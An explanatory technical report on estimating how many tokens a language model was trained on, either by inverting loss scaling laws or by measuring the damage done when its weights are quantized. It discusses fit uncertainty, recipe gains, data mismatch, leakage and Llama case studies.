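A fitting program searches for the constants with the smallest total error and reports one set. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternatives using four published collections of training runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from an Apple study and 81 from the open project Delphi. For each collection, they ran the standard procedure, recorded its fitting error and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. From these they picked the sets that predicted the highest and lowest loss for a model trained with 300 times the compute of the largest run.

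The two extremes' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. The search could have missed more extreme sets, so the true range may be wider.

Some of this disagreement comes from poor optimization. The standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so many other fits could match it. But better optimization would not remove all of the disagreement. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the lowest possible error but disagreed by a factor of 75.

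These factors describe extrapolation along the line D = 20N, where model size and text grow together, so they do not directly apply to estimating D at a fixed size. How far an evaluator must extrapolate depends on the model. The Chinchilla-optimal model in the example took 7.7 × 10²¹ operations to train, only 2.6 times as many as the largest of the 123 Chinchilla runs. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 240 times as many as that run, close to the distance at which the fits disagreed widely.

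At a fixed model size, more training shrinks only the data term of the loss. Under the 240-run fit, the loss of the 15-trillion-token model therefore falls about a third as fast per doubling of computation as it would along the line D = 20N at the same loss. A given difference in loss between the curves thus becomes a larger difference in the estimate of D.

An evaluator could report a range of token counts by solving for D from the measured loss with every set of constants that fits about as well as the best one. Mlodozeniec and Frei give an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the loss that all such sets predict for a chosen N and D. The evaluator could run it for many values of D and keep those whose limits contain the measured loss. For a law with three constants, each limit took under a minute to compute. For the usual five constants, they didn't have enough computing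 power to get tight guaranteed limits, so they used an ordinary search, which can make the range too narrow.

### Laws in which size and text interact

All the fits so far assume that the data term does not depend on the parameter count N. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. If the assumption held, the benefit of extra text would be the same at every model size. The estimated benefit instead varied with size, and in most places the larger models gained more.

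The data came from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced a law called Farseer. In Farseer, both the exponent and the coefficient of the data term depend on N, and the law has nine constants. Videau and colleagues propose a simpler law, Skaling, with one more constant than the usual formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. With k below 1, text and size reinforce each other. The law is just as easy to solve for D:

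D = (B / ((L − E)^(1/k) − A/N^α))^(1/β)

To compare the laws, Videau and colleagues grouped the runs by tokens per parameter, fitted each law to the runs that used less compute, and predicted the losses of the eight runs that used the most compute in each of 14 groups. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

| Law | Constants | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 |
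|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% |

Both interacting laws predict the overtrained runs better than the Chinchilla law does, by enough to matter when estimating D. For the 15-trillion-token model in the example, an error of 1.94% is 0.039 nats, more than the whole data term. An error of 0.42% is 0.0085 nats, which would keep the estimate between half and 2.4 times the true count. But the most heavily trained group in the table has 158 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of Llama 3 8B's ratio, so the table gives no evidence that the advantage holds for models trained that heavily.

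Farseer's results also depend heavily on the fitting procedure. When Videau and colleagues held out the runs with the most text for each model size, Farseer's error was 4.1%, against 2.0% for Chinchilla and 0.9% for Skaling. When they switched to the Farseer paper's fitting procedure, its error on these runs fell to about the same as Skaling's. Predicting the loss at larger D is the task closest to inversion, and for that task the fitting procedure mattered more than the choice between Farseer and Skaling.

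The extra constant, k, again makes it hard to split the loss into its parts. On the same 404 runs, E is 0.45 with the Chinchilla law and 0.03 with Skaling. Videau and colleagues explain that a lower k makes the loss level off more slowly, which has the same effect as a higher E, and that none of the runs are large enough to show which is right. They therefore do not conclude that a perfect model would have almost no loss. Inversion depends on the floor for one model size, which in Skaling is E + (A/N^α)^k. This floor is less sensitive to the trade-off than E alone, but runs with few tokens per parameter do little to constrain it. Farseer-style interaction terms also make it harder to learn from runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters. Kricheli and colleagues show that such a term adds another combination of constants that these runs cannot determine.

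How much the interaction matters depends on the data. On the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77, closer to 1 than the 0.31 to 0.45 on the two main collections, and Skaling was about as accurate as the simpler Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues estimated E on those runs as 1.91 with the Chinchilla law and 1.85 with Skaling. Earlier published values were 1.69, 1.82 and 1.89.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law with eight constants that separates the total number of tokens processed from the number of distinct ones, so it can describe training with repeated text. They fitted it to five published collections of training runs, including the overtrained runs of Gadre and colleagues. On the most compute-intensive of those runs, the refitted Chinchilla law was off by about 3.7%, more than the 3% error allowable in the 8-billion-parameter example. The new law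 had the smallest error in 16 of 18 tests across these collections and four experiments of their own, but all 18 tests predict the loss from known token counts. An evaluator has one measured loss and two unknowns, the total and distinct token counts, so this law can give D only if the evaluator also assumes how often the text was repeated.

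## What if the model was trained differently from the models behind the curve?

Inverting a scaling law assumes that the gap between the unknown model's loss and the lowest loss possible for its size depends only on the number of training tokens. Anything else that lowers the loss, such as a better optimizer or training text that resembles the test text, makes the estimate of D too high. The estimate is too low if something raises the loss, as fine-tuning usually does. In the 8-billion-parameter example, a shift of 0.067 nats in the loss is enough to confuse 20 tokens per parameter with 1,875.

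### Better recipes

A training recipe is everything the developer chooses apart from model size and the amount of text: the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and selection of text. Recipes improve every year, so newer models reach a given loss with less computation, and a curve fitted to older models overestimates their token counts.

The largest recent gain comes from Magic, a small company that builds coding models. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less computation. Magic fitted a scaling law to the held-out loss of runs of its current recipe, then used the curve to estimate the computation needed to match each rival's loss. On private code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.202 bits per byte after 9.67 × 10²⁴ operations, counted as 6ND with the active parameters as N. One of Magic's models reached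 the same score after 1.58 × 10²³ operations, 61 times fewer. The fitted curve gives a ratio of 48.

These are the company's own figures, and it publishes only the product 6ND for its own models, so an outsider can't tell how much of the saving was in tokens. Some of the saving may not come from the recipe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, which is inefficient if the only aim is a low loss per unit of computation. On the 240-run curve, a dense model with 20 tokens per parameter would match its loss with about a third of the computation. If that carries over to mixture-of-experts models, it explains a factor of 3 out of the 48.

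Suppose a training recipe reaches the same loss as the one behind the curve with 1/c of the computation. If it does so only by needing fewer tokens, the curve overestimates D by a factor of c. If the saving is split evenly between parameters and tokens, the model performs like one with √c times as many of each. The table shows the D that the 240-run curve would give under each assumption for an 8-billion-parameter model actually trained on 160 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

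| Efficiency gain c | Estimated D, saving all in text | Estimated D, saving split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 320 billion (40 per parameter) | 340 billion (42) |
| 5 | 800 billion (100) | 1.1 trillion (140) |
| 10 | 1.6 trillion (200) | 3.9 trillion (480) |
| 50 | 8 trillion (1,000) | none, loss below the floor |

With an even split, an efficiency gain of about 3.5 times would push this model past the dividing line of 83 tokens per parameter. Gains nearly that large are common. Magic puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.5 times the efficiency of Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark at 3.3 times. The Chinchilla curve dates from 2022, so a current training recipe is probably well over 3.5 times as efficient as the one behind the curve.

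When the curve is newer than the model, the error reverses and the estimate is too low. Take an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, with a recipe ten times less efficient than the curve's. If the inefficiency is split evenly between parameters and tokens, the estimate is about 36 tokens per parameter, which would wrongly class the model as Chinchilla-optimal.

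Changes to the training recipe can make a large difference for small models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. An evaluator who ignored the recipe would give every record run the same token count, because they all reach the same loss. But the contest measures time, which faster code can cut without reducing the number of tokens. Magic also found that many changes that help tiny models do nothing for large ones.

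### What the 2026 loss figures add

Developers seldom publish the loss of their best models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity, or loss in nats per token, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on held-out code from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8.

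The evaluation organization METR then fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after that. Progress would use up the 0.067-nat margin in the 8-billion-parameter example in about three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later rate.

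This comparison is rough because code has a much lower loss per token than web text, and the fall reflects larger models and more training text as well as better recipes. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation. It doesn't report N or D for the models, so nobody outside the company can separate the causes. Someone estimating D from one measured loss has the same problem.

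LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden drop is what one would expect if OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, recipes improve in jumps, and a model's release date is a poor guide to which curve fits it. Magic's chart also shows a jump, with a 24-fold gain in efficiency between its recipes of July and September 2026.

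Part of the drop could also be a measurement artifact. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Thezvi doubts this and notes that the held-out set is small.

### Training text unlike the test text

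A model predicts best the kind of text it trained on. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) measures the distance between a benchmark and the training data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution of the test text and P that of the training text. If a model had learned P perfectly, its loss on the test text would be

L = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the test text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor. The divergence is the extra loss from expecting P and getting Q. It is zero when the two are the same, and more training on P doesn't reduce it, so in the inversion it acts like an error in E. The reference models have a divergence of their own, already built into the fitted curve. The shift in the unknown model's loss is therefore the difference:

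shift = KL(Q‖P of the unknown model) − KL(Q‖P of the reference models)

A positive shift makes the estimate of D too low, and a negative shift makes it too high. The shift is negative when the model's training text was closer to the test text than the reference models' training text was.

Magic's measurements of two open models give an idea of how large the effect is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion and trained on 20 trillion. With active parameters as N, the 240-run curve predicts losses within 0.001 nats of each other, because DeepSeek's extra tokens make up for Nemotron's extra size. Any larger gap must come from the recipe or the text. The table assumes four bytes per token to convert the gaps into nats.

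| Test text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (bits per byte) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (bits per byte) | Nemotron's loss minus DeepSeek's (nats per token) | Magic's saving in computation against DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.203 | +0.003 | 48 times |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.406 | +0.006 | 45 times |
| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.434 | −0.008 | 120 times |
| Engineering papers | 0.403 | 0.405 | +0.006 | 48 times |
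| Mathematics papers | 0.354 | 0.360 | +0.017 | 21 times |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.425 | +0.008 | 29 times |
| Worked solutions to math problems | 0.678 | 0.619 | −0.164 | 127 times |

On code and papers, the two models' losses are within 0.02 nats of each other, although different companies trained them. On the worked solutions, which Kimi K3 wrote and Magic filtered for correct answers, Nemotron's loss is 0.16 nats lower. That is more than the whole gap of 0.135 nats between 20 and 1,875 tokens per parameter in the 8-billion-parameter example. NVIDIA may have trained on more text like these solutions, but Magic did not test that.

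The last column shows that recipe efficiency also varies with the type of text. The same recipe cuts the computation needed by a factor of 21 on mathematics papers and 127 on worked solutions, so correcting an old curve with one overall factor would still give wrong results for most individual texts.

Many developers now train their models partly on text written by other AI models, often stronger ones. A model that trained largely on such text has seen less human prose than its D suggests, so its loss on human prose is higher and the estimate comes out too low. If a similar AI model wrote the test text, the loss is lower and the estimate is too high. The safest test text is therefore ordinary human writing of a kind that the developer cared about. OpenAI warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on.

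### Leaked test text

If the training data included the test passages, the model may have memorized them. If it predicts a share f of the test tokens with almost no loss, the measured loss falls by about f × L, where L is the loss without memorization. For the Chinchilla-optimal model in the example, whose loss is 2.157, memorizing 1% of the test tokens lowers the loss by 0.022 nats and raises the estimate of D by about half. Memorizing 3.1% moves the estimate to the overtrained side of the line.

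Test leaks are more likely after more training, so they tend to support the right classification for an overtrained model, though for the wrong reason. They cause errors when a model was trained briefly on data that happened to contain the test.

Magic removed any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data or was too similar to it overall. It extracted the text for its test sets with a different program from the one in its training pipeline, because models can learn the quirks of such a program. For subjects that any developer would want in the training data, such as the key papers of a field, it had another company's model reword or summarize the documents so that a model could not score well by reciting them.

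Magic could search only its own training data, so the open models may still have seen some of the test text. Rewording also did not always work. Nemotron predicted specific numbers and phrases from the original medical documents so well that Magic suspects it memorized them.

### Repeated passes

The usual formula for the value of repeated text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens with varying amounts of repetition. If a developer has U distinct tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, the run is worth as much as this many fresh tokens:

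D_eff = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

Four passes over the same text (R = 3) are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, which is within the range of 3.0 to 3.9 that Huang and colleagues measured. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

Inverting the scaling law gives D_eff, which is lower than D when the training data is repeated. Using it as an estimate of D gives a number 7% too low after four passes over the data and about a third too low after sixteen. After a hundred passes, the estimate would be about a sixth of D. Getting from D_eff back to D requires a guess at U, the number of unique tokens, because four passes over 1 trillion tokens give about the same loss as a single pass over 3.7 trillion.

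Repeating data hardly matters for most large models. OLMo 2 32B made only 1.5 passes over its data, and the correction for that is under 2%. Repetition matters more for small models in languages or subjects with little text, where a developer may repeat a small collection dozens of times. Such a model counts as overtrained by its D but may look much less overtrained by its loss.

### Models released only after fine-tuning

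Some developers release only the fine-tuned assistant. Fine-tuning on conversations shifts a model's predictions towards the style of an assistant's answers, which usually raises its loss on ordinary documents. One open model with 253 million parameters had a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 27.0 on Wikipedia text after pretraining and 34.1 after fine-tuning on example conversations, an increase in loss of 0.23 nats. Further training to prefer better answers over worse ones raised the perplexity to 34.3, adding 0.005 nats.

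An increase of 0.23 nats would swamp the differences in loss that the estimate relies on. Adding it to the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens lowers the estimate to about 45 billion tokens, or under 6 per parameter. Small models trained on little text may well suffer more than large ones, so the 0.23 figure shows the risk but isn't a reliable correction for other models.

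When no base model is available, one option is to measure the assistant on plain documents, without the markers that normally frame a conversation, and treat the result as a lower limit on D. If that limit is far above 83 tokens per parameter, the model is very probably overtrained, provided that the recipe and the text match. A low result is only weak evidence that the model is not overtrained.

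If the same developer released both the base and assistant versions of another model from the same generation, one can estimate the shift from the difference in their losses and subtract it. The correction has to be accurate to well within 0.067 nats for the 8-billion-parameter case, and a developer may fine-tune a small model more heavily than a large one. Fine-tuning also affects how much rounding the weights damages a model, so using that signal instead does not avoid the problem.

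### Anthropic's objections to loss as a yardstick

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past them until they can better monitor their models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Some of these drawbacks matter much less for estimating D, which needs different things from the measurement than a limit on capability does.

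The main objection is that reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, can make a model far more capable without changing the loss of its base model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The loss for o3 is 0.902, and its score is 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

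The base model's loss doesn't reflect training done after pretraining, which is an advantage when estimating D, the number of pretraining tokens. Benchmark scores do reflect that later training, so they are a worse guide. They would suggest that o3 had much more pretraining than GPT-4.5, while the losses suggest it had less.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game a loss limit. This objection does apply to estimates of D, because a developer that wants to stay below the European Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations has the same reason to make its loss look high as one under a loss limit. Either could do so easily by releasing only a fine-tuned version, or by briefly training the finished model on unusual text. Loss is decent evidence of D unless the developer has a reason to hide it, in which case the evidence is weaker. The third worry, that limits on pretraining would push companies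 towards more reinforcement learning, doesn't affect the estimate.

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Microsoft avoided this problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. The two companies use the same tokenizer, and thezvi reports that the model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. When weights are released, an evaluator can measure every model's loss on the same text, converting to bits per byte where the tokenizers differ. But models with equal losses may have been trained on different numbers of tokens. MAI-2 Base could have reached 0.819 with more parameters and fewer tokens than OpenAI's model, or with a better training recipe.

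### Reducing the mismatch

Testing on several kinds of text helps detect mismatched data and leaks, since both usually affect some texts more than others. The evaluator estimates the token count separately from the loss on each text and compares the estimates. In Magic's comparison, the worked solutions would have stood out against the six other texts. Magic fitted curves for 167 subject areas. Adding more texts won't reveal a better training recipe, however, because a better recipe lowers the loss on nearly all of them.

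Text written after the model's release can't have leaked into its training data, but the evaluator has to run the reference models on it too. Magic used recent research papers with few citations, which are less likely to have spread across the web. New text mentions events and terms that are missing from older models' training data, so the reference models' data should end at about the same time as the unknown model's.

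To correct for a different training recipe, you need a curve fitted to models of the same family and period, and such curves are hard to find. In a family such as Qwen3, every size was trained on the same number of tokens, so the models show how loss depends on N but give almost no information about D. Checkpoints from the middle of a run vary in D, but they were saved before the learning-rate decay that lowers loss at the end. A curve fitted to them would overestimate the number of tokens a finished model was trained on.

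A more practical approach is to keep the shape of a published curve and correct its height. The evaluator picks open models with known N and D, released within a few months of the unknown model, and measures the loss of each on the same text. It is worth running them through two different inference programs, because Magic found faults in how some programs computed the probabilities. For each reference model i, one then works out how far the measured loss is from the curve:

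r_i = L_i − L_curve(N_i, D_i)

The average of these differences is the shift due to the period's recipes, and the evaluator subtracts it from the unknown model's loss before inverting the curve. Their standard deviation measures how much recipes and data vary between developers. In the 8-billion-parameter example, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.034 nats for the 0.067-nat margin to cover two standard deviations. The small gaps between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra on papers and code suggest that this is possible, but they come from a single pair of very large models. At 70 billion parameters the margin is only 0.03 nats, so the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.015 nats, which is smaller than the gap between the same two models on mathematics papers.

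## Does quantization damage grow with the number of training tokens?

Held-out loss becomes a weaker guide to D as a model trains longer, because the data term shrinks towards zero. Quantization damage, the rise in loss from rounding a finished model's weights to fewer bits, seems to grow with D. It is also the difference between the same model's losses on the same text before and after rounding, so much of what distorts the loss itself, such as a better training recipe or a different mix of training text, should cancel out.

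### How rounding works

Developers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number. Post-training quantization to P bits leaves only 2^P possible values, or 8 for 3 bits and 16 for 4. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a group:

spacing = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^P − 1)

Three bits can represent eight evenly spaced values. If a neuron's weights are −0.30, −0.12, 0.06 and 0.40, the eight values are 0.70/7 = 0.10 apart, and rounding changes the weights to −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The neuron multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds the results. With inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 1, rounding changes the sum from −0.08 to 0.00. At 4 bits the spacing would be about 0.047, and no weight would move by more than half of that.

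Most studies of quantization damage use GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), a cleverer method designed to keep each layer's output on sample text as close as possible to the original. GPTQ rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the error. In the example, rounding −0.12 to −0.1 raises the sum by 0.04, so GPTQ lowers each of the last two weights by 0.02. The third is now 0.04 and rounds to 0.0 instead of 0.1. GPTQ then raises the fourth to 0.42, which rounds to 0.4. The final sum is −0.10, an error of 0.02 instead of 0.08.

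Quantization damage is then

δ = loss after rounding − loss before rounding

Many papers report perplexity instead, in which case δ is the natural logarithm of the new perplexity divided by the old one.

### A law for the damage

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small language models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens of web text. The smallest model reached almost 900 tokens per parameter. They trained these models in 16-bit precision, rounded the finished weights with GPTQ and measured the loss again. At every model size the damage grew with the number of training tokens, and for a given number of tokens it was smaller in larger models. They fitted

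δ = C · D^γD / N^γN · e^(−P/γ)

with C = 0.0598, γD = 0.507, γN = 0.344 and γ = 0.591. Doubling D raises the damage by about 42%, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. The fit has an R² of 0.97, meaning that it accounts for 97% of the variation in damage, though this is on the same points that they used to fit it.

For the smallest models at the lowest precision, the damage eventually grew faster than the original loss fell, so more training made the rounded model worse. To estimate D, an evaluator therefore needs the loss before rounding as well as after, because a short run and a long one can have the same loss after rounding.

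Two other rounding methods, plain round-to-nearest and AWQ, gave the same pattern with slightly different constants. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding to protect those that matter most for the model's internal signals. Kumar and colleagues also found the pattern when they replaced the cosine learning-rate schedule with a linear one, but they checked this only on the 30-million-parameter model.

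### Why longer training might make a model fragile

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains, so that the same rounding error destroys more of it. In an appendix that they label speculative, they add two possible mechanisms. One is sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If rounding shifts the weights by a small vector ε, and the loss is near a minimum, then

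δ ≈ ½ εᵀHε

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Earlier research on other neural networks found that the largest eigenvalue of H tends to rise during training. That eigenvalue describes the worst possible direction, and rounding errors point in many directions at once, so Kumar and colleagues can only conjecture that the average case behaves the same way. The other mechanism is that features learned late may build on features learned early, in which case damage to the early ones spreads.

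Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*. They compared the weights at successive checkpoints and found large changes early in training but tiny ones late, often beyond the third or fourth decimal place. They argue that a model whose weights are still changing a lot has to tolerate changes of that size, while rounding pushes the weights of a model late in training far outside their recent range. The late changes could also be small because the learning rate falls, and *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes the damage to that fall rather than to the token count.

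Training gives a model some robustness to quantization. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compared trained models with randomly initialized ones after the same 4-bit rounding. The rounding changed the weights by about the same amount in both, but much less error built up inside the trained models, because the error each block of layers added tended to oppose the error it received. Any rise in fragility must therefore occur in a model that earlier training has already made more robust.

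### Solving the law for D

With N known and δ measured at P bits, the law gives

D = (δ · N^γN · e^(P/γ) / C)^(1/γD)

The exponent 1/γD is about 2, so a damage measurement that is 10% too high makes the estimated token count about 21% too high. Unlike the error in the loss method, this percentage doesn't depend on how long the model trained.

Kumar and colleagues' formula includes a fifth constant, b = 1.128, inside the exponential. They list it in the appendix but left it out of the printed formula to keep the formula readable. The constant multiplies every predicted damage by e^1.128, or 3.1, so using the printed formula without it would overestimate D by a factor of about 9.

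The table shows the damage predicted for the 8-billion-parameter example, with this constant included. The second law is similar, but Ouyang and colleagues fitted it to different models.

| Law | Bits | Damage at 160 billion tokens (nats) | Damage at 15 trillion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 4 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 3 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 4 | 0.037 | 0.40 |
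| Ouyang and colleagues | 3 | 0.18 | 1.9 |

Kumar's law predicts ten times as much damage at 15 trillion tokens as at 160 billion. This factor depends only on the ratio of the two token counts, so it is the same for models of any size, whereas the gap in loss between the two cases shrinks as models grow. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 194 per parameter. An evaluator using that point as a threshold would classify both cases correctly as long as the predicted damage was off by less than a factor of 3.2.

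Estimates based on quantization damage are also least sensitive to errors in measuring the loss when the model was trained on many tokens, which is where such errors hurt the other method most. An error of 0.02 nats in the 4-bit damage changes the estimate by about 10% for the model trained on 15 trillion tokens. For the model trained on 160 billion, the same error could produce an estimate anywhere from 40 to 360 billion tokens.

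Three bits is the better choice for a lightly trained model because the damage is about five times larger than at 4 bits, and so easier to measure. Measuring at both bit widths does not give two independent estimates of D, because under Kumar's law the ratio between the two damages is always 5.4, whatever D and N are. The second measurement mainly checks whether the law applies to the model. If the measured ratio is far from 5.4, the law's constants are probably wrong for that model.

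### The same pattern in larger models

Kumar and colleagues never trained a model with more than 220 million parameters for these tests, so using their law at 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens means extrapolating 36-fold in size and almost 600-fold in text. Ouyang and colleagues covered larger models by using Pythia, the same suite of open models that Liu and Gore analyzed. They took six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and 20 checkpoints of each, trained on between about 1 and 206 billion tokens. They stopped at 206 billion because Pythia's training text starts to repeat there. After rounding each checkpoint to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, they measured the damage on 1,000 web texts and fitted

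δ = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

The exponent on D is close to the 0.507 from Kumar's much smaller models, and the two laws agree within about 20% in the table above. This agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different models, different text and different formulas for the effect of bit width.

Ouyang and colleagues also proposed using damage to judge how thoroughly a model has trained. In their view, a model that loses almost nothing when rounded is probably undertrained. They calculated that the damage from 4-bit rounding would reach 0.2 nats after 4.5 trillion training tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters, 17 trillion for 70 billion, and 48 trillion for 405 billion.

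These thresholds depend heavily on the fit. When Ouyang and colleagues fitted the law to each rounding method separately, using only 4-bit results, the exponent on D was 0.655 for GPTQ, 0.595 for AWQ and 0.574 for bitsandbytes, a popular quantization library. With these exponents, the damage at 15 trillion tokens is 14 to 20 times the damage at 160 billion, instead of 11 times. The published thresholds match the 4-bit GPTQ fit. With the law fitted to all three bit widths, a 70-billion-parameter model reaches 0.2 nats at about 10 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. Ouyang and colleagues add that linear, exponential or logarithmic formulas might also fit their data reasonably well, and the predictions of these formulas could differ widely beyond 206 billion tokens.

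They also warn that the law may fail for models trained in several stages, and note that they did not test mixture-of-experts models. The second gap is serious for current open models because nobody has shown whether the damage to an expert depends on the total token count or only on that expert's share of the tokens.

### What happens on a real model

Llama 3 8B is a good test case because its token count is known and many researchers have tested its weights. In *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) quantized it with a range of methods and published the perplexity on several texts. They ran GPTQ both with a separate grid for every group of 128 weights and without groups. The table converts their 4-bit results to nats and applies Kumar's law to them.

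| Test text | Separate grids for groups of 128 | Damage (nats) | Estimated D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | yes | 0.064 | 0.4 trillion | 51 |
| WikiText2 | no | 0.138 | 1.9 trillion | 230 |
| C4 (web pages) | yes | 0.123 | 1.5 trillion | 190 |
| C4 | no | 0.249 | 6.0 trillion | 750 |

The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. All four estimates are too low, and the highest is 15 times the lowest. Two fall below the halfway point of 194 tokens per parameter, so an evaluator using either one would classify the model wrongly. All four rows use the same model and differ only in the test text and in how GPTQ grouped the weights.

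The effect of the test text is surprising, because Ouyang and colleagues found almost identical damage on WikiText2 and web pages for the largest Pythia model. One likely reason for the effect is that Huang, Zheng and colleagues also used WikiText2 as the sample text for GPTQ's adjustments, so the rounding was tuned to the test text. An evaluator should use different texts for adjusting the rounding and for testing the model.

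A model with almost no quantization damage is not necessarily undertrained. Llama 3 70B also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, which is ten times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. Its perplexity on C4 was 6.9 both before and after 4-bit quantization with grouped GPTQ.

Kumar and colleagues warn that their numerical constants are "unlikely to be useful" elsewhere, because the fitted values depend heavily on architecture and data. The Llama results show that the details of the rounding matter just as much. Training precision matters too. Kumar and colleagues found that later rounding does less damage to models trained with low-precision weights, because these models have already adapted to coarse values. For such models, damage is a poor guide to D, particularly if the training precision was close to the precision used in the test.

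### Comparing with a model whose token count is known

An evaluator can avoid the constant C altogether by rounding a reference model in exactly the same way. Dividing the law for one model by the law for the other cancels C, b and the effect of bit width, which leaves

D = D_ref · ((δ/δ_ref) · (N/N_ref)^γN)^(1/γD)

Huang, Zheng and colleagues also published figures for the first two Llama generations, so Llama 2 7B can serve as the reference for Llama 3 8B. Llama 1 7B was trained on 1 trillion tokens and Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText2 after 3-bit rounding in groups of 128.

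| Method | Damage, Llama 1 7B (nats) | Damage, Llama 2 7B (nats) | Damage, Llama 3 8B (nats) | Estimated D for Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 10 trillion |
| AWQ | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 13 trillion |
| Round-to-nearest | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 120 trillion |

Estimates from GPTQ and AWQ are within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, far closer than the estimates from Kumar's constants. The estimate from plain rounding is off by a factor of 8, though it gets the direction right. Kumar and colleagues found that plain rounding followed the same law in their small models, but here the damage rose much more steeply than the law predicts.

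Llama 2 7B trained on twice as many tokens as Llama 1 7B, so the law predicts 42% more damage, but all three methods damaged Llama 2 slightly less than Llama 1. Rounding the published perplexities to one decimal place could cause an error of about 13% in the Llama 2 figure for GPTQ, which is too small to explain the whole discrepancy. Using Llama 1 instead of Llama 2 as the reference would lower the GPTQ estimate of Llama 3's training tokens from 10 trillion to 4.4 trillion.

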